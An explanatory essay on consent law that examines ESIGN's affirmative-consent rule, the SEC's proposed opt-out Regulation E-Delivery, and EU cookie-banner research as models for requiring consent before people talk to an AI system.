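# Consent before talking to an AI: applying the ESIGN Act's rule on affirmative consent

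## What ESIGN requires before records can replace paper

The Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (ESIGN) is a 2000 US federal law that gives electronic signatures, contracts and records the same legal standing as paper ones. Many other laws require companies to give consumers certain information in writing, such as the cost of a loan. Under section 101(c) of ESIGN, a company can meet such a requirement with an electronic record only if the consumer has first agreed to receive it that way. This consent must be affirmative, meaning that the consumer says yes through a distinct act. The company may not infer it from silence, inaction or continued use.

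A similar rule could apply to artificial intelligence (AI). Before a chatbot or synthetic voice began a conversation, the company running it would have to tell the person that they are dealing with an AI system, not a human, and then wait for a clear yes. ESIGN does not require this, but it is a useful model because Congress faced a comparable problem in 2000, when companies wanted to move their customers to a cheaper medium that many could not yet use.

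Lawmakers can protect people during such a change in several ways. Under a notice-only rule, the company must tell people about the change but doesn't need their agreement. Under an opt-out rule, the change goes ahead unless the person objects. Under an opt-in rule, such as ESIGN's consumer provision, nothing changes until the person says yes.

### How Congress arrived at the rule

ESIGN started as a modest bill about signatures. Spencer Abraham, a Republican senator from Michigan, introduced it in March 1999 with Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, and three other senators. Wyden recalled in the Senate debate of June 15, 2000 (Congressional Record, 2000) that the sponsors wanted an electronic signature to carry the same weight as a handwritten one. Then the financial services and insurance industries asked them to cover electronic records as well, which was expected to save companies billions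 of dollars in paperwork. Consumer groups feared that companies would foreclose on homes or cut off health insurance by an email that the customer never saw.

Some senators worried that consumers would be unable to read electronic records. Paul Sarbanes, a Maryland Democrat, cited a 1999 Commerce Department report that about 70 percent of Americans had no access to the internet. Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, said that under the House's version of the bill, a business could have obtained "consent" simply by specifying the hardware and software the consumer would need. Ernest Hollings, a Democratic conferee from the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that a seller could use a lower price to induce a customer with no computer to agree to electronic documents. That customer would leave a face-to-face sale with no paperwork and perhaps no way to read the contract later.

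House and Senate negotiators settled on a stricter text. The House approved it 426 to 4 on June 14, 2000. ESIGN became law on June 30, and most of it took effect on October 1.

### The trigger is a duty to inform in writing

The ESIGN Act, now in the U.S. Code as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, opens with the general rule that no one may deny legal effect to a signature, contract or other record "solely because it is in electronic form". Section 101(b)(2) adds that the Act does not require any private person to use or accept electronic records. Section 101(c) sets conditions that apply when another statute, regulation or rule of law requires a company to give a consumer information in writing.

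Much ordinary business does not trigger the consent requirement. *Electronic Records and Signatures under the Federal E-Sign Legislation and the UETA* (Wittie and Winn, 2000) notes that a company normally needs no ESIGN consent to email sales literature or a contract, because no law requires it to provide those in writing. For example, an investment firm can email its advertising without consent, but it would normally need consent to email the written prospectus that securities law requires alongside the advertising. The rule also covers only records that go to the consumer, so it does not apply to a loan application that the consumer fills in and submits online.

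The conferees disagreed about how broadly to read the word "consumer," which the statute defines as an individual who obtains products or services primarily for personal, family or household purposes. In a joint statement, Hollings, Wyden and Sarbanes called for the broadest possible reading, including credit, insurance and even salaries and pensions. Abraham argued for a narrower scope in an explanation he placed in the Congressional Record's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (2000) on June 16. He thought section 101(c) should not apply where a statute protects both consumers and non-consumers.

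Even when a consumer clearly agrees to electronic records, the final bill, in the House of Representatives' *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (2000), leaves paper requirements in place for notices of utility shutoffs, foreclosure on a primary residence, cancellation of health insurance and recalls of dangerous products. Senator Abraham regretted this. He said a resident of northern Michigan traveling in the dead of winter would be glad to get an electronic notice that the furnace at home was subject to a recall.

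### A bank moves a disclosure from paper to email

Suppose a bank mails a credit card customer a monthly billing statement because the Truth in Lending Act, the federal law on disclosing the cost of credit, and its regulations require one in writing. The bank would like to email a PDF instead.

Before it asks for consent, it has to give the customer a clear and conspicuous statement covering these points:

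- any right or option the customer has to receive the record on paper;
- the right to withdraw consent later, and any conditions, fees or other consequences of doing so, which may include the end of the relationship;
- whether the consent applies to one transaction only or to identified categories of records over the life of the account;
- how to withdraw consent, and how to update an email address;
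- how to obtain a paper copy of an electronic record after consenting, and whether the bank charges for it.

The bank must also describe the hardware and software the customer needs to open and keep the records, in this case a device that can receive email and display PDF files.

The first item includes the word "any" because ESIGN does not create a right to do business on paper. Wittie and Winn read the section to mean that a provider may require customers to consent to electronic records, so long as it will supply a paper copy on later request, at least for a fee. Someone applying for a new card may therefore have to choose between accepting email and going to another bank. This is a weakness in ESIGN as a model for AI. A rule based on it would need to settle whether someone who refuses to talk to an AI is entitled to deal with a person or can be turned away.

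Section 101(c) requires that the consumer has "affirmatively consented", so silence does not count. The section never mentions silence, and the Act does not define consent, but if a failure to object were enough, the word "affirmatively" would add nothing. A customer can first consent in any form, including by signing a paper at a branch, but one who consents on paper must then confirm electronically. Whether the customer consents or confirms electronically, the way they do so must reasonably demonstrate that they can access information in the form the bank will use. Silence also fails this requirement, because a customer who does nothing has not shown that they can access the information.

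Suppose the bank emails a customer the required statement and a sample PDF on March 1, sends two reminders and hears nothing. The customer continues to receive paper, because ESIGN sets no deadline after which silence becomes consent, and continued use of the card is not consent either. The bank may email copies as a convenience, but it must still mail the paper versions. If it stops mailing them, it cannot rely on ESIGN to treat the email as a "writing", and it has failed to make a disclosure that the Truth in Lending rules require. Under an opt-out rule, the same customer would have received only email from the date the bank announced, and under a notice-only rule this would have happened even if the customer had replied.

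A customer can withdraw consent after giving it. If the customer consents in March and withdraws in September, the statements that the bank emailed in between remain valid, and the bank has a reasonable period to return to paper. It may charge a fee for the switch or close the account if it disclosed that consequence at the start. Wyden defended this arrangement by arguing that a vendor might offer a lower price to customers who take electronic records, and would not want to be held to that price after a buyer went back to paper.

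The bank might later replace its PDFs with documents that open only in its own app. If the change creates a material risk that the customer will be unable to open or keep future statements, the bank must describe the new requirements and let the customer withdraw without a fee or any condition it had not disclosed earlier. It must also obtain a new consent or confirmation that again demonstrates access. According to Hollings, a draft of May 15, 2000 would have left it to the consumer to buy the right equipment. Wittie and Winn presumed that a consumer who does not renew consent has withdrawn it, so a customer who ignores the second request also ends up with paper. If the bank skips the procedure, the customer may treat that as a withdrawal.

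### Silence in contract law and in the states' model law

Ordinary contract law similarly does not generally treat silence as acceptance, but it allows more exceptions. A dealer who writes "unless I hear from you by Friday, you have bought the car" cannot bind a recipient who throws the letter away. Section 69 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute, lists the main exceptions. Silence can bind a person who takes the benefit of offered services, having had a reasonable chance to refuse them and reason to know that the other side expected payment. It can bind a person who was told that silence would count as acceptance and who stayed silent intending to accept. It can also bind a person whose previous dealings with the other side make it reasonable to expect an objection if they do not accept. People can also accept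 by conduct, for instance by continuing to use a service after its terms change.

A bank could use those exceptions to argue that a customer had agreed to the switch to email by accepting years of notices without comment, or by making purchases on the card after the bank announced the switch. Section 101(c) rules out that argument, but only for disclosures that the law requires in writing. According to Wittie and Winn, ESIGN requires no agreement at all outside the consumer provision, and using an electronic record, or acting as though one accepts it, should be enough to show willingness.

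The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model state law, takes the looser approach throughout. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts legislation for states to adopt, approved it in 1999, and eighteen states had enacted it by the time ESIGN passed. UETA applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, but the agreement can be implicit. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000) contains the standard wording, under which agreement depends on "the context and surrounding circumstances, including the parties' conduct". Handing over a business card with an email address may be enough. So may ordering a book online, at least for correspondence about that order. The drafters thought that requiring an explicit contract would itself obstruct electronic commerce. Hawaii's version, which FindLaw (2025)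 reproduces, adds a restriction on agreements to deal electronically but exempts a "separate and optional agreement" made mainly for that purpose.

ESIGN requires a customer to consent affirmatively to electronic statements, whereas under UETA's test, a customer who gave the bank an email address and regularly answers its messages may well have agreed to them without ever saying so.

Which test applies can depend on whether federal or state law requires the disclosure. ESIGN lets a state displace section 101, for purposes of state law, by enacting UETA. Abraham took this to mean that the federal rules do not apply to matters of state law in a state with an unamended UETA. Hollings, Wyden and Sarbanes argued that the consumer consent requirements still apply unless the state expressly sets them aside, and that a state that passed UETA before ESIGN existed could not have meant to do so. This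 dispute does not affect the bank's billing statement, which falls under the federal Truth in Lending Act, but it does affect disclosures that only state law requires.

### The argument over "reasonably demonstrates"

The most contested words in the section were those about demonstrating access. Leahy, who developed them with Wyden, described them as a technological check that would guard against coercion and confirm that the consumer had a working email address. Sarbanes told the Senate that when the first draft of the conference agreement was emailed, many of the staff could not download it and needed paper copies delivered by hand.

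On June 15 Wyden described to the Senate the test he wanted. In response to an electronic inquiry from the vendor, the consumer "actually opens an attached document" and confirms this by email. There had to be a "two-way street", so it was not enough for the vendor to tell the consumer what software to have, or for the consumer to send a message saying only that the formats would work.

The next day Abraham and John McCain, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, put a different reading on record in a colloquy, an exchange of questions and answers that senators use to set out how they understand a bill. McCain asked whether a consumer could satisfy the requirement by confirming by email that he or she could access the specified formats. Abraham said yes, although Wyden had ruled out almost exactly that the day before. Abraham also accepted an affirmative answer to an electronic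 query, a line in the consent form in which the consumer acknowledges being able to open the records, or proof that the consumer had opened such a record.

On Wyden's reading, the bank has to send a sample PDF, and the customer has to open it and report back. On McCain and Abraham's reading, the customer can tick a box beside the sentence "I am able to open PDF files" without ever opening one. Abraham was not entirely consistent, though. The main example in the written explanation he submitted on June 16 was an email with attachments that the consumer opens and then confirms having opened, which is close to Wyden's procedure.

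ESIGN has no useful statement of managers, the joint explanation that House rules require a final bill's negotiators to supply and that readers would normally consult. The document with that title contains only a few sentences of procedure, recording that the managers met on May 18, 2000 and reconciled the two bills. Dingell (2000), a statement by John Dingell, the senior House Democrat among the negotiators, explains why. Late in the talks, staff of the conference chairman, Tom Bliley, asked to save time by not drafting an agreed statement, and the Democrats reluctantly agreed. Wyden described the same bargain as a "gentleman's agreement" among the signers after difficult and contentious negotiations.

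Bliley and Abraham then each inserted a long explanation into the record, in the format of a managers' statement. Dingell protested that these were the views of two individuals, that several of their assertions were wrong and that some conflicted with the statute's text. Hollings, Wyden and Sarbanes had meanwhile submitted their own statement. We therefore can't treat any reading of the demonstration clause, including Wyden's, as the agreed intention of Congress.

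The statute's text probably favors Wyden's reading when the records will arrive as attachments, because a reply by email shows that the consumer has email but very little about whether they can open a PDF. If the disclosure is in the body of the email, a reply comes much closer to proving that the consumer can access the records, and the two readings nearly agree. Wittie and Winn conceded that the literal wording seems to require the act of consent to prove access, as ticking a box inside a file of the relevant type would. They thought this impractical because a consumer could not tick and return a read-only PDF, and an account that used several formats would need several consents. Relying on the colloquies, they preferred a flexible standard under which the consumer has the chance to try a sample record and then affirms that it opened.

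Phil Gramm, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had a more basic objection. Paper faces no such test, and Gramm said electronic commerce should not be restricted more heavily than the quill pen. Leahy answered that the test happened only once and that many technology firms already ran one as good business practice.

Section 104(d) of the Act lets a federal agency exempt a category of record from the consent rules if electronic commerce would otherwise face a substantial burden and the exemption would not increase the material risk of harm to consumers. Congress ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, to use this power at once for certain mutual fund prospectuses.

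### How far the rule reaches

Three provisions limit the effect of section 101(c), and each matters more for a conversation with software than for a document.

Under section 101(c)(3), no one may deny the validity of a consumer's contract solely because the company failed to obtain electronic consent, or confirmation of consent, in the way the demonstration clause requires. Leahy explained that companies had feared customers would back out of binding contracts by refusing to confirm. If the bank in the example fails to meet the demonstration requirement, the customer still owes the balance on the card. But the bank has not provided its statement in writing, and Wittie and Winn noted that section 101(c)(3) does not protect it from regulators or from liability under other laws. The section mentions only the electronic consent and demonstration requirement, so it does not directly address a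 company that never obtained any affirmative consent. In that case, the effect on the contract depends on the law that required the disclosure and on ordinary contract principles.

Under section 101(c)(6), an oral communication or a recording of one does not count as an electronic record for purposes of the consumer provision unless other applicable law provides otherwise. Leahy's reason was that consumers can keep a written notice, consult it and later use it as proof, which they cannot do with a telephone call. Wittie and Winn found this "almost theological". They argued that people can keep and replay a recording too, and that the clause, taken literally, would stop a company from giving a blind customer an audio version of a required disclosure. They also expected that mobile phones would soon read text aloud and take spoken replies, and feared that the ban would interfere with this.

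Abraham interpreted the clause narrowly, claiming that it excluded only speech that is neither authorized by other law nor created or stored digitally. Nothing in the statute's wording supports the part about digital storage. Abraham's further point, that consumers may still sign by voice, has better support. The clause restricts the form of the record that the company delivers, so a customer can say "I agree" aloud to the company's written text.

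The third provision, section 101(h), concerns "electronic agents", which the Act defines as computer programs or other automated means that someone uses independently to initiate an action, or to respond to records, without a human reviewing the action at the time. A contract is not invalid solely because such a program helped to form or deliver it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. If a bank's software approves a card application without human review, there is still a contract. Although ESIGN requires consent to electronic documents, it does not require the bank to tell the applicant that no human took part, or to get the applicant's consent to dealing with a program.

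### The 2001 study and later criticism

Congress ordered a review of the demonstration clause before anyone had used it. Section 105(b) gave the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, twelve months to weigh the clause's benefits against its burdens. The FTC and the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, requested public comments in February 2001 and received 32 responses from consumer groups, banks, technology companies and academics. On April 3 they held a public workshop with 21 participants in its roundtable discussions. They published the results of the review in the *ESIGN Report* (2001).

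Consumer advocates and state law enforcement agencies supported the clause. They argued that it kept companies from sending electronic notices to people without internet access, made consumers more aware of what they were agreeing to, and gave customers who had signed up in a shop or an office time to reflect before confirming at home. Some participants thought honest firms could use compliance to set themselves apart from dishonest ones. Several businesses thought a record showing that the customer could open the documents would help them in a later dispute.

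The complaints, mainly from financial firms, were that an extra step might confuse customers or drive them away, especially when a deal began face to face and the customer had to finish it on a computer at home. Firms might also keep using old formats because a change of technology could mean asking for consent again. One workshop participant suggested that companies would avoid PDFs, even though they are harder to tamper with, because moving between a secure website and a PDF is technically difficult. Others said that existing laws against fraud and unfair trade were already sufficient.

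The FTC and NTIA concluded that the demonstration clause's benefits had so far outweighed its burdens, and advised Congress not to change the statute. They acknowledged that their evidence was thin, as the law had been in force for less than nine months. Participants agreed that there was not yet enough data to compare benefits and burdens quantitatively, or to tell whether fraud would rise without the clause. The agencies reported no figures on how many consumers consented, gave up partway or stayed with paper. As Congress had instructed, they evaluated only the demonstration clause and not the rest of the consumer provision. The study reasonably supports the view that businesses could tolerate the clause in its first months, but it cannot show that asking for affirmative consent left consumers better informed. Wittie and Winn had already warned that long and repetitive consent forms might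 frustrate people more than they empowered them.

Pressure to drop the demonstration grew as the technology became familiar. In January 2021 a taskforce of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer finance, called both the demonstration and the required statement of hardware and software "antiquated". Banking Exchange's *Is it Time for the Resign of the E-Sign “Reasonable Demonstration?”* quotes the taskforce's reasoning that PDF software is now free, widely available and compatible with most systems, so there is less danger that people will agree to notices they cannot open. The taskforce also wanted Congress to consider letting people consent by simply stating that they agree. The ABA Banking Journal's *GOP Senators Re-Introduce ABA-Backed E-Sign Modernization Bill* (2022) reports that four Republican senators reintroduced a bill to remove the demonstration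 that year, after the Senate Commerce Committee had passed an earlier version in the previous Congress.

The taskforce had a good answer to Wyden's worry about attachments that will not open, but a weaker one to Sarbanes, who denied in 2000 that the check was a transitional measure. Sarbanes pointed out that paper mail comes to the door free of charge, while email requires a device and a paid connection. Better file formats do not change that. The demonstration clause was still in the U.S. Code when the Government Publishing Office certified the text in August 2025. The exemption the SEC proposed in 2026 goes further than the clause's critics did, because it would cover affirmative consent itself.

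## The SEC's 2026 proposal to drop affirmative consent

On July 16, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed Regulation E-Delivery, a rule that would let companies, brokers, funds and investment advisers send investors legally required documents electronically without first getting their affirmative consent. Firms now generally mail these documents unless the investor asks for electronic versions. The proposal would replace that opt-in rule with an opt-out rule, so a firm could move an investor from paper to email if the investor didn't respond.

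### What would take the place of consent

A firm could rely on the rule if the investor has provided an electronic address, the firm has prominently disclosed that it will send the documents there, and the investor has not opted out. Investors who have not provided an electronic address would continue to receive paper. The firm could send documents without personal financial information in the body of an email or as an attachment. For documents with that information, it would send a link to a page protected by a password or similar safeguard. Firms would also need procedures for detecting failed deliveries, such as bounced emails, and for getting a new address or returning to paper.

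People who now receive paper would get two paper notices, at least 180 days and then 30 days before the change. Suppose a brokerage mails trade confirmations to a customer whose email address it has on file. It could send the notices on January 2 and June 1 and, if the customer didn't respond, switch them to email on July 1. Under ESIGN's consumer provision, the brokerage would have to keep mailing paper until the customer consented to the switch.

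The proposal would not require a paper notice after the switch, although the SEC asked commenters whether it should. Each electronic delivery would explain how to go back to paper, but a customer who never opens the emails won't see those instructions.

The proposal is more generous than ESIGN in one respect, because firms would have to supply paper for free, while ESIGN lets them charge for it. Under Regulation E-Delivery, an investor could opt out of electronic delivery at any time, for all documents or only some.

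### The exemption from ESIGN

ESIGN is only part of the reason firms ask for consent. Most securities disclosures don't have to be "in writing", so section 101(c) doesn't apply to them. Firms ask anyway because, under SEC guidance from 1995, 1996 and 2000, they should have evidence that an electronic document will reach the investor, and informed consent is the usual evidence. The SEC can replace its own guidance. But prospectuses, trade confirmations and some other notices do have to be in writing, so the SEC needs the exemption power in section 104(d)(1) to drop ESIGN's consent requirement for them.

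To use that power, the SEC must satisfy the section's two tests, one on the burden to electronic commerce and the other on the risk to consumers. On burden, the SEC argues that ESIGN's steps confuse people, some of whom think they have signed up for electronic delivery when they never completed the confirmation. It also argues that the steps get in the way of investors who would rather consent by telephone or on paper. These complaints are about how people must give consent, so a narrower exemption that accepted spoken or handwritten consent would address most of them without treating silence as agreement.

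To address the risk of harm, the SEC cites the safeguards and evidence that most investors prefer electronic documents. But the majority's preference is weak evidence about the people Congress was worried about, who might miss an email or be unable to open it. The SEC acknowledges that emails can land in a spam folder, passwords can deter people, and some readers find complex material harder to follow on a phone.

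### What investors choose and what they put up with

When SEC staff surveyed 4,295 investors in 2025, nearly 80 percent preferred some form of electronic delivery for documents without personal information, and about 63 percent preferred it for documents with personal information. The Investment Company Institute, the trade group for funds, estimates that 82 percent of fund accounts already receive shareholder reports electronically and 92 percent receive prospectuses that way. Electronic delivery has evidently spread despite the existing system.

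Surveys differ on how many people receive paper against their wishes. In a survey for Broadridge, a company that handles investor communications, 31 percent of investors received shareholder reports and proxy materials by post, and 23 percent wanted to. For trade confirmations, the figures were 17 and 15 percent. Other surveys suggest a larger mismatch. The ICI found that 32 percent of fund investors who received some paper said they had already signed up for electronic delivery. AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans, found in 2022 that only three in ten people who received paper statements from retirement accounts had actively chosen paper, while 58 percent had accepted the default.

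The AARP finding supports the SEC's view that people who receive paper do not necessarily prefer it. But it also suggests that people will put up with email they did not choose. If so, a low opt-out rate would not show that they were content with it.

The SEC has no measured opt-out rate for Regulation E-Delivery, so it assumes that 5 percent of paper recipients would opt out. It says it knows of no academic study comparing paper and electronic delivery of these documents. It relies instead on research on defaults in other settings, including a 2001 study in which Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that participation in a 401(k) retirement plan changed greatly under automatic enrollment.

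The 5 percent assumption is hard to reconcile with the Broadridge survey. Investors generally had to ask for email delivery, so most of those who prefer paper probably still get it. If so, as many as three-quarters of the people who receive shareholder reports by post want them that way. Either far more than 5 percent will opt out, or many people who would rather have paper will get electronic documents instead. The ICI found that 79 percent of fund investors who received only paper supported an electronic default, but people can support that default for investors in general and still want paper themselves.

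The same assumption drives the estimate of savings. The SEC expects 95 percent of firms to adopt the new default and 95 percent of their paper recipients to stay with it, which would cut mailings by about 90 percent. At roughly 80 cents per mailing for most documents, it estimates savings of $462.6 million a year:

- $196.5 million for funds;
- $127.9 million for companies sending proxy materials;
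- $103.0 million for brokers;
- $35.2 million for investment advisers.

If half of the paper recipients opted out, the total would fall to about $240 million.

Against these savings, the SEC itemizes compliance costs of about $730 million at the start, including $217 million to print and mail the two notices, and about $180 million a year after that. Investors would gain financially only to the extent that firms passed their savings on. The ICI's savings estimate, $589 million to $797 million a year for funds and their shareholders, is much higher than the SEC's, but its study also included account statements, which the rule does not cover.

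### The arguments in the comment file

Supporters mostly argue that internet use has become much more common since the SEC wrote its guidance. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Letter to the SEC on E-Delivery* notes that in 1995 the SEC expected paper to remain available until electronic media became "more universally accessible and accepted", and argues that this happened long ago. The share of American adults who use the internet rose from roughly half in 2000 to about 96 percent in 2025, and from 14 to 90 percent among those 65 and over. The SEC adds that people can search an electronic document, enlarge its text or have an AI tool summarize it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Welcomes SEC’s E-Delivery Proposal* (2026) also calls for legislation to give the change "durable certainty".

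Supporters have sometimes overstated the survey evidence. *Letter Type A*, a form letter in favor of the rule, claims that 88 percent of investors prefer electronic delivery as the default. In the ICI's survey, 88 percent of fund investors agreed that such a default was a good idea as long as people could still request paper at no cost.

Opposition predates the proposal. AARP, the AFL-CIO union federation and several consumer groups signed the National Consumer Law Center's *Concerns Regarding Electronic Delivery of Financial Statements as Default* (2025), as did trade associations for makers of paper, envelopes and greeting cards. *Letter Type B*, a form letter against the rule, argues that the SEC has not shown that affirmative consent is preventing firms from expanding electronic delivery. This is a fair challenge to the claim of a "substantial burden", because many fund accounts already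 receive electronic documents.

Other opponents object to the shift in responsibility. Smith (2026), in *File No. S7-2026-25*, argued that an opt-in rule rightly makes firms, not investors, responsible for ensuring that disclosures arrive. A company that delivers such documents for the securities industry, commenting under the name A A (2026), supported modernization but warned that "delivery is not the same as receipt". Some evidence supports this worry. In a 2020 paper that the SEC cites, industry groups acknowledged that companies' use of online access for proxy materials correlated with lower rates of investor voting, though they expected better-designed electronic formats to raise participation.

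The comment period ended on September 21 (Simpson Thacher, *SEC Proposes to Greatly Enhance Electronic Delivery of Required Disclosures*, 2026). Three days later, a coalition that includes the paper and envelope industries announced that more than 100,000 Americans had filed comments against the rule (PaperAge, *Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose SEC's Regulation E-Delivery*, 2026). That total is better evidence of an effective campaign by businesses with an interest in paper than of what investors in general think. Law360's *SEC E-Delivery Plan Draws Access Concerns, Enviro Praise* reports that state regulators, labor unions and at least one member of Congress urged the SEC to reconsider, while Wall Street groups and environmental advocates praised the plan.

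The SEC's (2026) comment file lists six staff meetings about the proposal since the deadline, held between September 23 and November 12, all with financial firms or their representatives. AARP had met with the staff earlier, on September 9. In late November, the rule still appeared to be only a proposal.

### Earlier attempts to make electronic delivery the default

In 2020 the Department of Labor let administrators of workplace retirement plans send documents electronically by default. Trade associations were soon urging the SEC to let firms "flip the model" in the same way, according to InvestmentNews' *Trade groups join push for e-delivery of investment documents*. Congress then reversed part of the Labor Department's change in the SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022, which generally requires 401(k)-type plans to provide at least one paper statement a year, and traditional pensions at least one every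 three years, for plan years beginning after 2025. Exceptions include plans that let participants request electronic statements.

In 2018 the SEC adopted an earlier version of this approach, Rule 30e-3, which allowed investment funds to post shareholder reports online and mail investors a paper notice, such as a postcard, of where to find them. Consumer Action (2016) had opposed the proposed rule, saying it would "degrade disclosure for millions of American investors". In 2022 the SEC withdrew the option from mutual funds and other open-end funds, leaving it available to closed-end funds and certain insurance accounts. The SEC now proposes to rescind the rule because Regulation E-Delivery would make it unnecessary.

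The E-SIGN Modernization bills in Congress would have changed less than the SEC's proposal. They would have removed the reasonable-demonstration requirement but kept affirmative consent, and consumer groups still opposed them.

Other bills would require the SEC to make the change it has now proposed on its own. The House passed one in 2024 as part of a larger securities bill, largely along party lines, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2024), which opposed it. 401(k) Specialist's *Paper Cuts* (2025) describes a later Senate bill from Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, with cosponsors from both parties. It would direct the SEC to write rules making electronic delivery the default while letting investors opt out. Section 205 of the House's INVEST Act of 2025 contains similar language, but Congress had not enacted the act when the SEC published its proposal.

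### Which reasons carry over to AI

Two of the SEC's reasons depend on electronic documents having become familiar. Nearly everyone can now open one, and investors have used email long enough to know whether they prefer it to paper. The point about access applies fairly well to AI, since someone typing to a chatbot can evidently use it. The point about preference does not, because liking PDFs is no evidence that an investor wants an AI system to handle an insurance claim or a medical question. Researchers would have to ask about those uses separately.

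Even if people became as used to AI as they are to email, replacing an employee with an AI system would still differ in important ways from sending a document electronically. The SEC notes that its rule would not affect the content of the information investors receive, and a prospectus has the same text on paper and on a screen. An AI system, however, may give a different answer than the employee would have. The person may also be unable to tell that a voice on the telephone is AI, even after years of using chatbots, whereas anyone can recognize an email. Familiarity could therefore weaken the case for asking permission without weakening the case for AI disclosure.

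The arguments about cost and inconvenience don't depend on familiarity. Companies save money by using AI in place of staff, and some people who would have been happy to continue will drop out at any consent step. But Congress required affirmative consent in 2000 even though cheaper delivery was already a main attraction of electronic records.

The safeguards that make the SEC's opt-out rule tolerable would be harder to reproduce for conversations with AI. Firms can offer free paper because a typical mailing costs them less than a dollar, but to offer a human alternative they would have to pay someone to hold the conversation. Under the SEC's proposal, investors who receive paper would also get two letters and have 180 days to object. A conversation with an AI system starts within seconds, and a person who objects halfway through may already have disclosed something they would have told only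 to a human.

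## Cookie banners under Europe's opt-in rule

The SEC proposes to let silence count as agreement, but the European Union has applied the opposite rule to nearly every website its residents visit. Websites store small files called cookies on visitors' devices. Some cookies keep a login or a shopping basket working, while others track the visitor so that companies can target advertising. EU law requires a site to get consent before it sets tracking cookies, and the banners that ask for it are the largest trial so far of a rule that silence is not consent.

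### What counts as consent

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, as amended in 2009, requires consent before storing or reading information on someone's device, with an exception for what is strictly necessary to provide a service the person requested. The definition of consent comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. Under Article 4(11), consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the person must signal it by a statement or a "clear affirmative action". Recital 32, part of the law's explanatory preamble, adds that silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity are not consent. In ESIGN, readers have to infer this from the word "affirmatively".

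The Court of Justice of the EU applied the rule to a German prize draw. In 2013 the company Planet49 asked people entering the draw for their names and addresses and showed them two checkboxes. The first was empty, and people had to tick it to enter, which meant agreeing to advertising from other companies. The second was already ticked and allowed cookies that tracked their behavior on advertisers' websites. People could untick it and still enter. A federation of consumer organizations sued, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court whether leaving the second box ticked amounted to consent.

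In *Planet49* (2019), the CJEU held that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. Someone who leaves the tick in place may not have read the text beside it or even noticed the box, so a company cannot tell objectively whether that person agreed. The court applied this rule under both the GDPR and the older law that the GDPR replaced, whether or not the cookies contained personal data. It also required sites to tell users how long cookies last and whether third parties can access them.

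The court did not decide whether Planet49 could make consent to advertising a condition of entering the draw, because the German court had not asked. The same issue arises with "cookie walls", which shut out visitors who refuse cookies. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reports that several regulators leaned toward treating these walls as illegal in many or all cases, but that the law was still unclear. ESIGN is more permissive, since it lets a company turn away a customer who will not accept electronic records.

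### How design changes the answer

The default has by far the largest effect on whether people accept cookies. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues tested banners on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website between November 2018 and March 2019. One version listed categories of cookies with a checkbox for each. Among visitors who accepted or declined everything, 83.55 percent accepted when the boxes were already ticked, and 0.16 percent accepted when they were empty. Data from Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners, showed a similar gap. Across roughly 3 million choices on 2,000 sites, 98.84 percent accepted with ticked boxes and 5.59 percent with empty ones. Most people evidently submitted whatever the banner showed them. A company that pre-ticks the boxes can therefore report overwhelming consent from people who would have submitted empty boxes just as readily.

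People also consent more often when refusing takes extra clicks. Nouwens and colleagues gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that inserted consent pop-ups into their normal browsing. Moving the "reject all" button off the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. The exact figure is uncertain because the participants were mostly students, recruited through a university mailing list and an author's personal network. But *SoK* (2023), a review of research on internet privacy rules, gives a similar range of 20 to 30 points.

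*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), a larger experiment, found a smaller effect. It showed 563 American internet users six randomly assigned banner designs, first on 20 websites they were told to visit and then during a week of ordinary browsing. The baseline banner showed "accept all", "reject all" and "settings" together, without favoring any. Hiding the reject button cut refusals by 17.8 percentage points on the assigned sites and 9.4 points in ordinary browsing, and raised acceptance by about 8 and 5 points. Only 24 and 14 percent refused the baseline banner, so there were fewer refusals to prevent.

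Hiding the accept button had a much larger effect, reducing acceptance by 46 points on the assigned sites and 43 points in ordinary browsing. In ordinary browsing, most people who would have accepted closed the banner instead of looking for the missing option.

The effect of layout is less consistent. In Farronato and colleagues' experiment, putting "accept all" at the top raised acceptance by 3.8 percentage points in ordinary browsing, and also graying out the other buttons did not raise it further. Utz and colleagues found a larger effect among mobile users shown only an "accept" button, of whom 50.8 percent clicked it when it was highlighted and 39.2 percent when it was not. They also found that 37.1 percent of visitors responded to a box in the lower left corner and 2.9 percent to a bar across the top. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024), a study of real banner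 use, found that position affected refusals on desktop computers but not on phones, where either kind of banner covers much of the screen.

### Too many requests

Critics of consent rules argue that requests multiply until nobody reads them. The American legal scholar Daniel Solove probably stated this view best in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). Solove argued that a person might handle one company's request sensibly, but that too many companies collect data for anyone to manage them all, even if each offered a clear and simple choice. People also cannot foresee what companies will learn by combining facts disclosed at different times. In *The Crisis of Consent* (2014), Bart Schermer, Bart Custers and Simone van der Hof added that stricter consent requirements can backfire, because people who must agree constantly stop treating agreement as important.

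Nouwens and colleagues found that the typical site listing its tracking partners named 315 of them. Where sites described these partners, the descriptions averaged 7,985 words, or about 32 minutes of reading. Visitors in Utz and colleagues' experiment typically answered the cookie banner in four to eight seconds. Of the 61 survey respondents who had clicked on the banner, 44 said they clicked because it annoyed them. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a 2024 German survey in which 76 percent of internet users found banners annoying.

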